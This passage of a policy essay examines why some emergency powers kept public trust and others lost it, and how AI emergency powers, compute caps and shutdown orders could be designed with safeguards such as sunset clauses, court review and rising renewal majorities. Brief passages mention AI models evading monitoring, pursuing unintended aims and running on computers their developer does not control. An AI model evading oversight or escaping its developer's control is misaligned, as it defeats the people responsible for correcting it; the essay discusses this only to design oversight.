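A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also objects to the incentives such a limit would create. Developers could adjust training to worsen a model's score without making the model weaker. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will pursue aims nobody intended. He would also track the finished model's abilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories.

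Anthropic has a reason to dislike this measure. Its models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which spreads the same uncertainty over more predictions and lowers the score per token. As Davidmanheim explains, Anthropic would appear closer to any limit if the comparison didn't adjust for this. Standardizing the measure could fix that problem but not the first objection, though two of the three comparisons supporting that objection use OpenAI's models. Kaplan's alternative is more informative but harder to turn into a rule, because people can keep disputing how well a model evades monitoring.

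Competing AI companies that agree to slow down could also break antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a legal defense for voluntary agreements that the president approves, and the Institute for Law & AI lists an agreed pace for training runs as one possible use. The companies would then need the president's consent for their limits, and he could ask for something in return.

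### Who would control a worldwide cap

The most serious objection to a global limit on compute is that whoever enforces it would hold a dangerous amount of power. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by a specialist who advised the US government on chip export controls, makes this objection. It argues that a pause is harmless only if the means of enforcing it are, although supporters often present it as a harmless alternative to a large risk of extinction. A body that controlled the world's AI chips would need severe powers over an extremely valuable resource, and a government that captured it could make its own rule permanent. The danger is greater when democracies are already weakening. The essay's author thinks this risk is probably significantly larger than the one such controls would prevent.

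AI chips are harder than uranium to monitor without intruding on private use, though advocates of controls often compare the two. Uranium in bulk has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the fuel without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips do many kinds of legitimate work for many different people. The author spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while leaving the others private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

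One reply is multiparty control, which Sastry and colleagues discuss. Under it, a risky training run could go ahead only if several parties consented. This would stop a single government from using the system to exempt itself. It would do less against several governments acting together, or against one that seized the data centers on its own territory. Each party could also trade its consent for favors.

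Another reply is to limit what inspectors see. To enforce a cap on scale, they need to know only whether a great many chips are working together on a program, not what the program is for. Manufacturers might even build the limit into the hardware by restricting how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody could join enough of them for a huge training run. This avoids part of the essay's argument about privacy, though engineers would have a strong incentive to find ways to train over slower connections.

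The third reply is to keep thresholds narrow. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, use compute controls only where acting in advance is justified, and periodically review the list of controlled technology. This works well at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because few organizations can cross it. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in four and a half years, and 1,000 H100s could finish it in a month. Thousands of companies and universities could own or rent that many chips. Regulators would then have to either miss dangerous models or lower the threshold and end up with the intrusive regime that the essay describes.

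Supporters of a cap can fairly answer that power over compute is already concentrated. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies increasingly control access to the most advanced computing, and in June 2026 a letter from one cabinet member cut off users around the world. Still, several rivals who check each other are safer than one authority with no rival. Even OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which asks for common limits, says competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The objection is convincing against a permanent cap with a low threshold but weak against reporting rules or a register of large clusters. The essay itself accepts some export controls and a duty on sellers to know their customers.

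### Sovereignty and fair shares

Opponents of a compute treaty would probably argue that it violates national sovereignty, as critics of the WHO have. The charge would be largely true of the treaty, unlike of the WHO, which can only make recommendations. A treaty body with only that power would not stop anyone. An effective body would have to send inspectors into data centers and forbid things that national law allows, and its supporters would have to defend those powers openly.

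Consent would be hardest to get for changes to the threshold. If dozens of parliaments had to ratify every reduction, the new threshold would be out of date before it took effect. Reductions could instead bind every country that failed to object in time, but opponents could then make the same complaint about consent that they made against the International Health Regulations. A schedule of reductions in the original treaty would let parliaments vote on them once, in advance, but nobody can forecast algorithmic progress well enough to write a good one.

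How to share computing power fairly could be just as divisive. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, many poorer countries have no frontier models and care most about getting chips, data and computing power, while the so-called middle powers have lost interest in strict rules because they fear being left behind. A cap would hold these countries below a level that American and Chinese companies had already passed. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Many still complain that the nuclear powers did not keep that promise. A similar bargain for AI might offer countries guaranteed access to the best permitted models, or a share of computing time, in return for accepting a cap.

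Developing countries can bargain with virus samples in the pandemic talks, but most of them have no leverage over compute. The countries that do are rich ones in the supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Poorer countries would therefore have good reason to insist on seeing the terms of access before they sign, as they did with the Pandemic Agreement. After June 2026, they would also want to know whether an American official could still cut off that access.

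## What separates the powers that kept trust from those that lost it

Anyone drafting a compute treaty would want to know why people came to distrust some emergency powers and not others. The cases so far are a poor guide on their own, since most are well known because people attacked them. Officials acted hastily in nearly all of them, but they may have been just as hasty when creating powers that nobody minds. For comparison, the US Congress created federal deposit insurance during the banking crisis of 1933, and Americans still rely on it.

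### Deposit insurance, a crisis measure that lasted

About 4,000 American banks suspended operations in 1933, and their depositors lost $540 million, according to a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. President Franklin Roosevelt opposed insuring deposits, and the president of the American Bankers Association called the idea "unsound, unscientific and dangerous". But voters so clearly wanted deposit insurance that one of its main opponents in the Senate allowed it into his own banking bill.

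Deposit insurance began in January 1934 with a temporary fund that covered up to $2,500 per depositor. The law that created the fund also scheduled a permanent scheme to start six months later. Congress postponed that date and rewrote the terms in 1935, so the temporary fund lasted longer than planned, but nobody had promised that the insurance itself would end. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve Banks supplied the starting capital, and insured banks paid a levy. In 1934, nine insured banks and 52 uninsured licensed banks failed. In its annual report, the FDIC credited other causes for the small number of failures, including government loans to banks and the collapse of many weak banks the year before.

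According to the FDIC (2026), no depositor has ever lost insured money in a bank failure. The evidence of public trust is more mixed. In April 2023, after two large banks had failed, 48 percent of Americans told Gallup they were worried about their deposits, although most of them probably had insured accounts, according to Axios' *About half of Americans are worried about their bank deposits, per Gallup* (2023). In a 2025 survey by the Financial Health Network, 61 percent agreed that financial institutions keep deposits safe. A 2020 poll for the American Bankers Association found that three in four people valued the insurance, but the association had an interest in that result. A retired nurse's aide interviewed by Fortune (2023) had limited confidence in banks but didn't worry about her own savings, because they were far below the insured limit. The polls mostly ask about banks, so they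 can understate trust in the insurance among people like her.

People's behavior is also some evidence. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Banking Analytics* (2026), the uninsured share of bank deposits fell from 47.4 percent in late 2021 to 40.7 percent in mid-2024, partly because of the 2023 bank turmoil and partly because pandemic payments ended. Brookings recounts that Congress temporarily raised the insured limit to $250,000 in 2008 and made the increase permanent in 2010. The change caused no backlash, even though it was a clear example of a ratchet.

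Deposit insurance differs from most of the other cases because officials must pay every insured depositor and have little choice about whom to help. It hardly counts as an emergency power under the definition in section 1. When officials did use discretion in March 2023, to protect deposits above the limit at the two failed banks, critics called it a bailout. Deposit insurance shows that a crisis measure can keep public trust, but not that a power to act quickly with few checks can.

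### The cases side by side

Several cells in this table, especially those on benefits and equal treatment, are judgments that other people could make differently.

| Power and trigger | Legal basis | Secrecy | Expiry | Who bore the cost | Visible benefit | Equal treatment | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records (9/11) | Secret reading of the Patriot Act | Until 2013 | Yes, renewed | All phone users | Almost none | Yes | Ended in 2015; narrower version lapsed in 2020 |
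| Section 702 (9/11) | 2008 law | Partial | Yes, renewed | Americans whose messages the FBI searched | Some, mostly secret | Many improper searches | Lapsed in June 2026; collection can run to March 2027 |
| UN blacklist (terrorism) | Security Council resolutions | Evidence | None | People listed, some by mistake | Hard to see | No hearing | Kept, with an ombudsperson |
| TARP (2008 panic) | New law | No | Yes, kept | Taxpayers | Banks repaid, but few people knew | Banks got more than homeowners | Ended on time |
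| Consumer bureau (2008 panic) | New law | No | None | Lenders | Some, for borrowers | Disputed | Exists, but does much less |
| Euro rescues (debt crisis) | New treaty and stretched EU rules | Private talks | First fund only | Debtors, through cuts; creditors, through guarantees | Euro survived | Harsher on debtors | Permanent fund, with an unused credit line |
| English lockdowns (Covid-19) | 1984 act | No | None for the act | Nearly everyone | Deaths prevented, but unseen | Leaders broke the rules | Rules ended; act remains |
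| US governors' orders (Covid-19) | Old state laws | No | Often renewable by governors | Nearly everyone | Deaths prevented, but unseen | Disputed | At least 26 states weakened health powers |
| WHO flu declaration (2009) | Health regulations | Committee's names | Advice lapses unless extended | Governments that bought vaccine | Little, as the flu was mild | Some advisers had industry ties | Kept, with more openness |
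| AI export order (2026) | Stretched export law | Confidential letter | None | Anthropic and its users | None shown | One company | Lifted after 18 days; power remains |
| Deposit insurance (1933 crisis) | New law | No | First fund only | Insured banks | Bank runs became rare | Same limit for all | Still in force |

### Which suspected causes fit

Secret reinterpretation of a law probably explains the anger over phone records, but it explains few of the other losses of trust. TARP and the lockdowns lost trust even though they were public. Edward Snowden's leaks exposed both the phone records program and collection under Section 702, but Congress kept renewing Section 702. Members had voted openly for its basic design, and the oversight board had found it useful. This suggests that a secret program can survive exposure if officials can then point to a clear vote and good results.

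Officials used several of these powers beyond their original purpose. A court ruled against the phone records program for this reason, and it was lawyers' main objection to the AI export order. The public seems to mind this less than courts and lawyers do. Paulson asked for money to buy mortgages and spent it on bank shares, yet much of the fury in 2009 was about bonuses at AIG. The English lockdowns were bitterly controversial even though the government imposed them under a public health law, in keeping with its purpose.

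Emergency powers may lose trust when they help the people blamed for the crisis. This explanation fits TARP and the first loans to Greece well, and critics of the 2009 flu declaration made a similar complaint about vaccine makers. Deposit insurance complicates it, because the program also rescued the businesses of bankers, whom the public thought poorly of in 1933. But the payments went to depositors, the banks paid a levy, and the bankers' association had urged Roosevelt to veto the law, so the program was hard to describe as a gift to bankers.

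The best evidence for any single cause of lost trust concerns leaders who break their own rules, because the study of the Cummings affair had comparison groups. This explanation applies only where leaders have to follow the rules themselves, so it can't explain distrust of bank rescues or foreign intelligence.

Another theory is that some powers lose trust because people can't see what they prevented, which is a real difficulty for defenders of Section 702 and the lockdowns. Deposit insurance is prevention too, but in 1934 people remembered the bank runs of the year before and could see that they had mostly stopped. Insured banks also had to display a sign. The ECB's promise of 2012 lowered borrowing costs just as visibly, but a fall in Spanish bond yields meant little to people who were still out of work, and trust in the bank kept falling until 2014.

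Party loyalty better explains which people attack a power than whether the power is attacked at all. Most House Democrats turned against renewing Section 702 once President Trump was in charge of it. But leaders of both parties backed TARP, and people on the left and right still came to hate it.

Unequal treatment fits more of the cases in the table than any of these factors. Critics could point to it in the bank rescue, the euro programs, the Downing Street parties and the order against a single AI company. The phone records program is the clear exception, since people objected to it because it treated everybody alike. Complaints about unfairness may also be partly a result of distrust rather than a cause, because people who already distrust a government are quick to see its decisions as unfair.

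### Evidence from elections, epidemics and disasters

Larger samples can test some of these ideas. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) compares the results of 827 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870 with the dates of 103 banking crises. Far-right parties, tracked from 1919, won about 6 percent of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after. A stricter method, which follows each recession from its start and controls for growth and inflation, gives a rise of about 30 percent, which would lift a 6 percent share to about 8 percent. The far left did not make similar gains.

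Funke and colleagues found no similar shift after ordinary recessions, or after very deep slumps without a banking crisis. In *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), they add that most of the effects fade within ten years. They suggest that voters may regard banking crises as "inexcusable" and resent bailouts. If so, that would support the idea that people object most to help for those they blame, but the election results don't prove this explanation. Rising inequality or uglier disputes between debtors and creditors, which they also mention, might explain the same pattern.

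Epidemics seem to damage trust for longer. Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy linked Gallup interviews with 750,000 people in 142 countries to records of epidemics since 1970. People with the highest exposure to epidemics between the ages of 18 and 25 were 5.1 percentage points less likely to have confidence in their government than people with no exposure, and 7.2 points less likely to trust that elections were honest. *The political scar of epidemics* (Saka, 2021) reports that the effect lasts at least two decades and appears only in democracies.

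The loss of trust after epidemics looks more like anger at weak government than at overbearing government. *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy, 2024) found that the loss was largest under governments with little capacity to make policy, which were also slower to act on Covid-19. It extended to public health systems but not to other institutions. However, the interviews ended in 2018, before Covid-19, and the study compares people by the severity of the epidemics they lived through, not by how strict the rules were. Eichengreen and colleagues also note that the loss of trust goes with lower income and unemployment later in life, so some of it may be economic disappointment. The study therefore doesn't show how much the lockdowns reduced trust, but it suggests that doing too little also reduces it.

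The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared constitutions to study whether broad emergency powers work. They report that at least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Where a constitution makes it easier to declare one, governments do so more often after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, about one in seven, to be unlawful. They found that autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break the constitution in this way.

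The two economists also compared natural disasters in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. Among disasters that affected similar numbers of people, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more extra powers in an emergency, especially the power to suspend rights. The economists suspect that governments use these powers for other ends. But the pattern was much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If using the powers caused the deaths, the pattern should have been stronger where a government had declared one. Sweeping powers may be a sign of other problems with a country's government that the comparison did not capture. Even so, the results do not support the usual defense of such powers, that people give up some rights in return for more safety.

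### What criticism does to trust

In *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (2023), Dellmuth and Tallberg find that public belief in the legitimacy of international organizations varies over time but has not generally declined. They have also run experiments to test whether criticism can reduce it. In January 2015 they asked almost 10,000 people in Germany, the UK and the United States to rate their confidence in bodies such as the UN and the IMF from 0 to 10. Most people first read a short, randomly assigned statement in which a government, a civil society group or the organization itself praised or criticized the organization.

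Criticism lowered confidence by 0.28 points on average, and praise raised it by 0.24. Statements about how democratic the organization was had about as much effect as statements about how well it solved problems. This matches the argument in section 1 that good results and good procedure both matter.

The two political scientists conclude that criticism sways opinion more easily than praise, but the evidence for this is thin. The two effects differ by only 0.04 points, and praise from governments and civil society groups moved opinion slightly more than their criticism did. A more useful finding is that organizations' praise of themselves had no reliable effect. The study did not test the WHO, but if the same holds for it, that would help explain why the sovereignty clause in the Pandemic Agreement seems to have reassured so few opponents. The same words might have reassured more of them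 if they had come from a government or charity they already trusted.

### Kreuder-Sonnen on why some powers last

In *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, a summary of his 2019 book for E-International Relations, the German political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen offers a theory of when international organizations keep their emergency powers. He argues that after a crisis, those who gained from a new power try to make it normal, and those who lost try to contain it. Which side wins depends on whose claims about proportionality the audience finds more believable. People are more likely to accept that a power is necessary if the crisis seems severe and lasting, and that it works if they can see results. Opponents do best when the power interferes with widely accepted individual rights.

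His main test compares two powers that the UN Security Council took after September 11, when it began to make general laws for all countries and expanded its blacklist. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both, so their influence alone can't explain why the results differed. The lawmaking became normal, and when the Council did it again in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, supporters dismissed objections as "legal niceties". The blacklist denied individuals a hearing, and opposition to it peaked when fear of terrorism had faded, so the Council had to accept limits. Both powers survived, so "rollback" in this theory can be quite modest.

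The theory also fits the ECB. Its bond-buying promise had visible results and did not directly restrict anyone's personal rights, and the bank gave itself a broader version of that power in 2022. WHO members made permanent many of the powers the organization had assumed during the SARS outbreak, but they demanded more openness after the mild flu of 2009. If the theory extends to national governments, it also fits the phone records program, because that program was intrusive and nearly useless.

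Arguments about proportionality work less well where one actor can decide the outcome alone. The United States and Argentina left the WHO regardless of what other members considered proportionate. Section 702 lapsed because of a dispute over who would run the intelligence agencies, and the Commerce Department lifted its AI order after private bargaining. Vabulas (2020), in *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, asks whether powerful states decide the outcome. She also argues that a "ratchet" may be a reform that members wanted because the old procedures were inadequate, and that the book's analysis should be extended to crises in which an organization took no new power.

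That last gap matters for any claim about how common the ratchet is. *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021) states that emergency regimes tend to become normal. But Astrid Séville, a contributor to the same collection, cites Germany's handling of Covid-19 as evidence that institutions can hold up well when the law behind them is well designed.

### Losing trust is not the same as losing power

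The ECB lost much public trust in the euro crisis but became more powerful. Its independence rests on a treaty that voters can't easily change. The European Stability Mechanism also kept its legal powers, but it can lend only if governments want to borrow, and in 2020 distrust helped keep them away. TARP was deeply unpopular when it ended, but it ended because it reached its expiry date.

An agency can also lose power without a collapse in public trust. The consumer bureau lost much of its capacity after a president who opposed its work took control of it, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council released its last company when new officials chose to. Neither change followed a documented fall in public confidence. For the people who run such an agency, the approval of a president or a few legislators may matter more than public opinion.

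The phone records program lost both trust and power, and so did health officials in many American states. The officials' loss of power may outlast the distrust that caused it, because a legislature has to act again to restore a power it has banned.

### How much eleven cases can prove

Six possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only 11 cases. Some cases are also connected. The 2008 panic produced both TARP and the consumer bureau, and both surveillance programs grew out of the same attacks. The one clear success is in the table because it was already known to be one.

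So few cases can show that a suspected cause is not always at work, but they can't show how much each cause matters or that removing one would have saved a particular power. The causal evidence is much better where researchers had a real comparison group, as with the Cummings affair and the experiments on international organizations, but those studies cover short periods and small changes in opinion.

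There is only one such order on AI to study, and nobody seems to have surveyed the same people before and after it was issued. The order was secretive, legally strained and aimed at one company, so it would have been hard to tell, even from a good survey, which of these features bothered people most.

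## How AI emergency powers could be designed to withstand the charge of a power grab

The June 2026 order was secretive, legally strained and aimed at one company, and a better law could address each fault separately. Section 1 divided the "power grab" charge into three claims: that a power is unlawful, that officials abuse it, and that they wanted it for its own sake. The table lists ten safeguards and the claim each mainly addresses.

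| Safeguard | Claim it mainly answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment before the crisis | Unlawful | Legislators may misjudge the danger |
| Defined trigger | Unlawful or abused | An unforeseen danger may not fit |
| Graduated measures | Abused | A mild first step may fail |
| Different bodies to declare and to use the power | Wanted for its own sake | Hours of delay |
| Equal treatment of rival firms | Wanted for its own sake | Rivals' models need testing too |
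| Written and published reasons | Abused | May point attackers to a flaw |
| Fast court review | Unlawful | Officials must show a judge secret evidence |
| Expiry with a vote to renew | Abused | The power may lapse while the danger lasts |
| Legislative override | Abused | A hostile majority can end a justified order |
| Review afterwards | Abused or wanted for its own sake | None in speed, some in secrecy |

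### Rules written before the crisis

A legislature that creates the power in advance can hear opponents and set limits before officials have a particular company in mind. Officials then have less need to stretch an old law, as Lutnick did with export controls. In 2008 the Treasury guaranteed money market funds with a reserve meant for currency markets. Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* says people are likely to accept successful improvisations like this as legitimate. This suggests that creating the power in advance matters most when a measure goes badly, and nobody can know beforehand whether one will.

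Passing a law before a crisis also does little if officials can use a different one when the crisis comes, as British ministers did for the lockdowns of 2020. An AI law should therefore apply its safeguards to any order that restricts a model, "regardless of the authority used", as the Center for American Progress recommends.

The law also needs a trigger, meaning the harm and the evidence that officials must establish before they act. Legislators can define the harm as a result, such as a model running on computers that its developer doesn't control, and leave the cause open. This addresses Carl Schmitt's objection, quoted in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* (Criddle, 2010), that "the precise details of an emergency cannot be anticipated", because legislators don't need those details. Someone must still enforce the definition. The 2001 authorization named the people behind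 the September 11 attacks, but presidents later used it against ISIS.

Graduated measures give officials options between doing nothing and ordering a full shutdown. Rasser proposes four steps. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and monitoring. If a model gave wrongdoers moderate help, the developer would have to limit access and keep better logs. If a model had a high-risk ability and people could get around its safeguards, it would face temporary restrictions. An emergency order would be for acute threats to national security. In June officials went straight to the top step over a flaw that Anthropic later fixed with a filter. Officials will sometimes start at too low a step, so they need to be able to move to a higher one within hours.

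### Who declares the emergency, and who acts

The Roman Republic separated the power to declare an emergency from the power to act on it. When the Senate asked for a dictator, one of the two consuls appointed him but could not choose himself, and the dictator had to leave office within six months. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom broke the time limit. He doesn't want to copy this system, because a modern country would be replacing its most experienced leaders just when it needed them. But an AI law could borrow the narrower rule that whoever enforces an emergency order may not also declare the emergency.

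Dividing the decision has some modern support. Ginsburg and Versteeg, who surveyed checks on governments during the pandemic, argue that several institutions are more likely than a lone executive to produce a fair, time-limited response, according to the Comparative Constitutions Project's *New article by CCP co-director explores executive power in times of pandemic*. Their argument concerns emergencies with a range of possible responses. An AI attack in progress may leave only one or two, so the argument applies better after the first day than during it.

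Divided control also suits public opinion, because many Americans don't trust the federal government with AI. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that 31 percent trust it to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed. In a Pew survey from the spring of 2025, which asked a different question, 44 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. Trust was higher among Republicans (54 percent) than Democrats (36 percent), probably partly because a Republican was president. If so, a power held by one official will lose the trust of about half the country each time the presidency changes parties.

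Equal treatment counters the suspicion that officials are retaliating against a company over a dispute. In May 2026, a month before the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) advised the White House that reviewers should step aside while their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company under review. The rule is sensible, but it would not have applied to the order, which came from the Commerce Department, because Anthropic's dispute was with the Pentagon. Extending the rule to the whole executive branch would leave nobody to act. Rasser would instead give the leaders of a new review agency fixed, staggered terms, but the Supreme Court let presidents fire the consumer bureau's director at will despite a fixed term. Testing competitors' models for the same flaw is a more dependable protection, because it produces results that outsiders can compare.

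### Reasons and judges

A company can't contest an order, and voters can't judge it, if officials keep their reasons secret. In the *Kadi* case, the reasons for freezing a man's assets proved too weak to support the freeze, but it took him almost 12 years to find that out. But publishing exactly how a jailbreak works would help attackers until the developer fixes it. Officials can avoid most of that risk by immediately announcing the order, the type of danger and the end date, and withholding the technique for a set number of days.

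Ackerman observes that some of the information a government keeps secret in an emergency has little value a week later. For information that stays sensitive, he would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and complete, immediate access to documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing party would pick the one it objected to least. The committees would decide what to release. Their members would not want to protect the government from embarrassment, but they would fear being blamed for a damaging leak.

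Courts need a deadline for ruling on the use of AI emergency powers, as well as jurisdiction to review it. After September 11, the Supreme Court did not rule on the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004. Posner and Vermeule's *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* adds that even the Court's later rulings gave detainees more legal process without ordering anyone's release. Judges may also simply accept what officials tell them. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that judges should stop deferring when there is reason to believe officials are lying about an emergency or have grossly exaggerated it. A judge reviewing an AI order would need an independent technical adviser to tell whether officials had done either.

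### Sunset clauses in Britain, Australia and Canada

A sunset clause puts the burden of justifying a power on those who want to keep it. Some scholars think such clauses do more harm than good. *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) argues that worried legislators pass overreaching laws because they will expire, and that the deadlines then fail to correct the mistakes. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) reports a similar complaint, that the clauses are the "spoonful of sugar" that gets bad legislation through Parliament.

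British experience supports the critics. In 2003 the House of Lords debated whether ministers could go on detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. Only four members spoke, including the minister seeking renewal, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*. Thirteen members of the Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects without a trial. In 2016 a committee spent 32 minutes on extending a later version for five years. One of its members complained that nobody had told the committee how well the measures had worked.

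Australia did better with a law that required a review before its powers expired. SECILE's *D3.2 Report on Legal State of the Art* (2016), from a European research project on counterterrorism, describes a 2003 law that let the intelligence service detain and question people to gather information about terrorism. Under a sunset clause, the powers were to lapse after three years, and a parliamentary committee had to examine them before then. The committee held four public hearings, received 113 submissions and made 19 recommendations. The government accepted six in full and six in part, which gave people held under the law better protection. But the committee wanted the powers to expire again after five and a half years, and the government chose ten. Of more than fifty Australian anti-terrorism laws, only four had a sunset clause.

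In Canada, police powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning lapsed in 2007. A speaker at a later committee hearing noted that terrorism prosecutions had gone ahead without them (openparliament.ca). This suggests that the police could manage without the powers, although Parliament brought both back in 2013. The separate review of the whole law arrived years late, and the Commons committee's membership changed between hearing most of the evidence and drafting the report, according to IRPP's *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law*.

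Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, conclude that sunset clauses are effective safeguards only if legislators draft them well and attach a substantive review. The three countries fit that conclusion, though SECILE warns that Australia's improvements may also have depended on who sat in Parliament at the time. Berman's argument is strongest against an expiry date with no review attached, but even that can force a decision. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* credits the 2015 deadline with making Congress settle the dispute over phone records, which might otherwise have dragged on. An AI law could require an independent reviewer, with access to the classified tests, to report before each renewal vote.

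An override lets legislators end a power before it expires. The National Emergencies Act originally gave Congress that ability, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress has had to pass a law, which the president can veto. Majorities in both houses are therefore not enough to end an emergency (Weitzman 2021). In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. Expiry is the stronger check because it doesn't require a bill that the president could veto. Overrides can also go too far, and Schwab considers the limits that states put on governors after Covid-19 constitutionally suspect. An override should end a particular order but leave the measure available for future emergencies.

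Reviews after the event do not slow the response to an emergency. But Lynch (2012), in *The Impact of Post-Enactment Review on Anti-Terrorism Laws*, compares Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and finds that such reviews often have only limited success. Ackerman would put an opposition member in charge of the inquiry and require a public report within a year. The main British report on pandemic decisions took more than five years.

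### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ordinary renewal can become a habit, so Ackerman would make each renewal harder than the last. The president could act alone for one week, or two if Congress was not in session. After that, the emergency would end unless enough legislators voted to continue it. The table shows the votes needed if every member takes part.

| Vote | Share needed | Senate | House | Senators who can end it |
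|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, for two months | Majority | 51 | 218 | 50 |
| Second, for two months | 60 percent | 60 | 261 | 41 |
| Third, for two months | 70 percent | 70 | 305 | 31 |
| Every later vote | 80 percent | 80 | 348 | 21 |

Suppose the Senate approves an AI emergency by 90 to 10, then renews it by 82 to 18 and 74 to 26. Each of those votes is enough, but the fourth requires 80 percent. If 74 senators again vote to renew, the emergency still ends after a little over six months. A government that wanted to declare a new one immediately would also need 80 percent, and that threshold would fall in stages every two months.

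The rule gives a president reason to behave well from the first day, because he will soon need votes from the other party. It also helps legislators who supported the emergency at first to change their minds without looking weak. The obvious danger is that 21 senators could end a justified state of emergency out of spite. Ackerman still prefers the rule to a fixed limit like Poland's, which allows only one 60-day extension. He thinks that if the law ends a state of emergency while the crisis continues, officials will be tempted to break the law.

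Governments can also avoid the rule. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a 60 percent vote from the second extension onwards. But during Covid-19 the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law instead of a state of emergency, and a minister kept extending it for two years.

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. If politicians go along with emergency power because they find it useful or are afraid to resist it, it is hard to see why they would vote for a rule that makes them resist. The best reply is that legislators might accept the rule in a quiet year, when neither party knows who will be president in the next crisis.

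### Whether law matters in an emergency

Posner and Vermeule would expect most of these safeguards to fail. They argue that in a crisis the public wants action, and legislators and judges know how little they understand, so they have no real choice but to hand power to the executive. In their view, politics restrains the executive instead. The Bush administration claimed much less power in 2008 than it had in 2001, which they attribute to its loss of popularity and credibility, and to sharper disagreement about who would gain from a bank rescue, rather than to a difference in the law.

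*Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a critical review of Posner and Vermeule's later book, opens in September 2008, when Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders that they had reached the limits of the Fed's legal authority. Paulson then went down on one knee to the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, and begged for a new law. The scene is awkward for Posner and Vermeule because Paulson would not have needed her help if legal limits had no force. They could answer with the June order, which stretched a statute and ended before any judge had examined it.

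Posner and Vermeule are probably right that a court will rarely stop a popular president in the first days of a crisis. But voters and legislators can't punish an unjustified order unless they find out that it was unjustified. Written reasons, independent tests and renewal votes give them ways to find out, so these safeguards are worth having even if Posner and Vermeule are right about what restrains presidents.

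The law professor Oren Gross draws a more radical lesson, which Ackerman summarizes and rejects. Gross suggests that officials facing a grave danger should openly break the law and then ask the public to approve what they did. If the public refuses, the officials face the legal consequences. This has the real advantage of keeping emergency measures from becoming precedents. Ackerman objects that officials who make a virtue of lawlessness could whip up fear and never stop.

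The proposal suits AI badly for two other reasons. A shutdown normally needs the developer's cooperation, and a company has no duty to obey an order that officials admit is unlawful. The public would also judge by results, but people would not see the disaster that a successful shutdown prevented.

### Attackers who read the rules, and officials who misuse them

Attackers can learn from published triggers what will provoke a response. A criminal could keep each attack just below the threshold, though that would limit the damage. A hostile government might stage an incident to get a rival's best model switched off. With graduated measures and quick testing, a faked incident would restrict access to only one of the model's functions for a few days. Legislators can also publish the type and scale of harm that justifies an order while the testing agency keeps its methods secret.

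A more serious possibility is that the person holding the power will abuse it. A president could use a shutdown order to punish a developer that refuses to help him spy on opponents. The first protection is to keep the power narrow. Authority to stop a model should not include authority to use it, demand early access to it or change its lawful answers. The second is review by a judge who examines the facts without deferring to the president. An article in The Dispatch argues that this is ordinary judicial work, because judges routinely apply legal terms to facts. Neither protection would work against a president who ignored court orders, but legislators can still decide whether such a president should also inherit a broad, lawful power to switch off AI systems.

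Officials may also fail to act. *Executive Overreach and Underreach in the Pandemic* reports that some leaders did almost nothing about Covid-19. Similarly, a president with friends at an AI company might leave a dangerous model online. If the testing agency recommends an order and the responsible official refuses to issue it, the agency should have to tell Congress within a day.

### Shutdowns, licenses and compute controls

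An emergency AI shutdown has to work within hours, so most checks on it must come afterwards: a hearing within days, a short time limit, and a renewal vote if officials want more time. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal suits this power well, because a shutdown that lasts six months is no longer an emergency measure.

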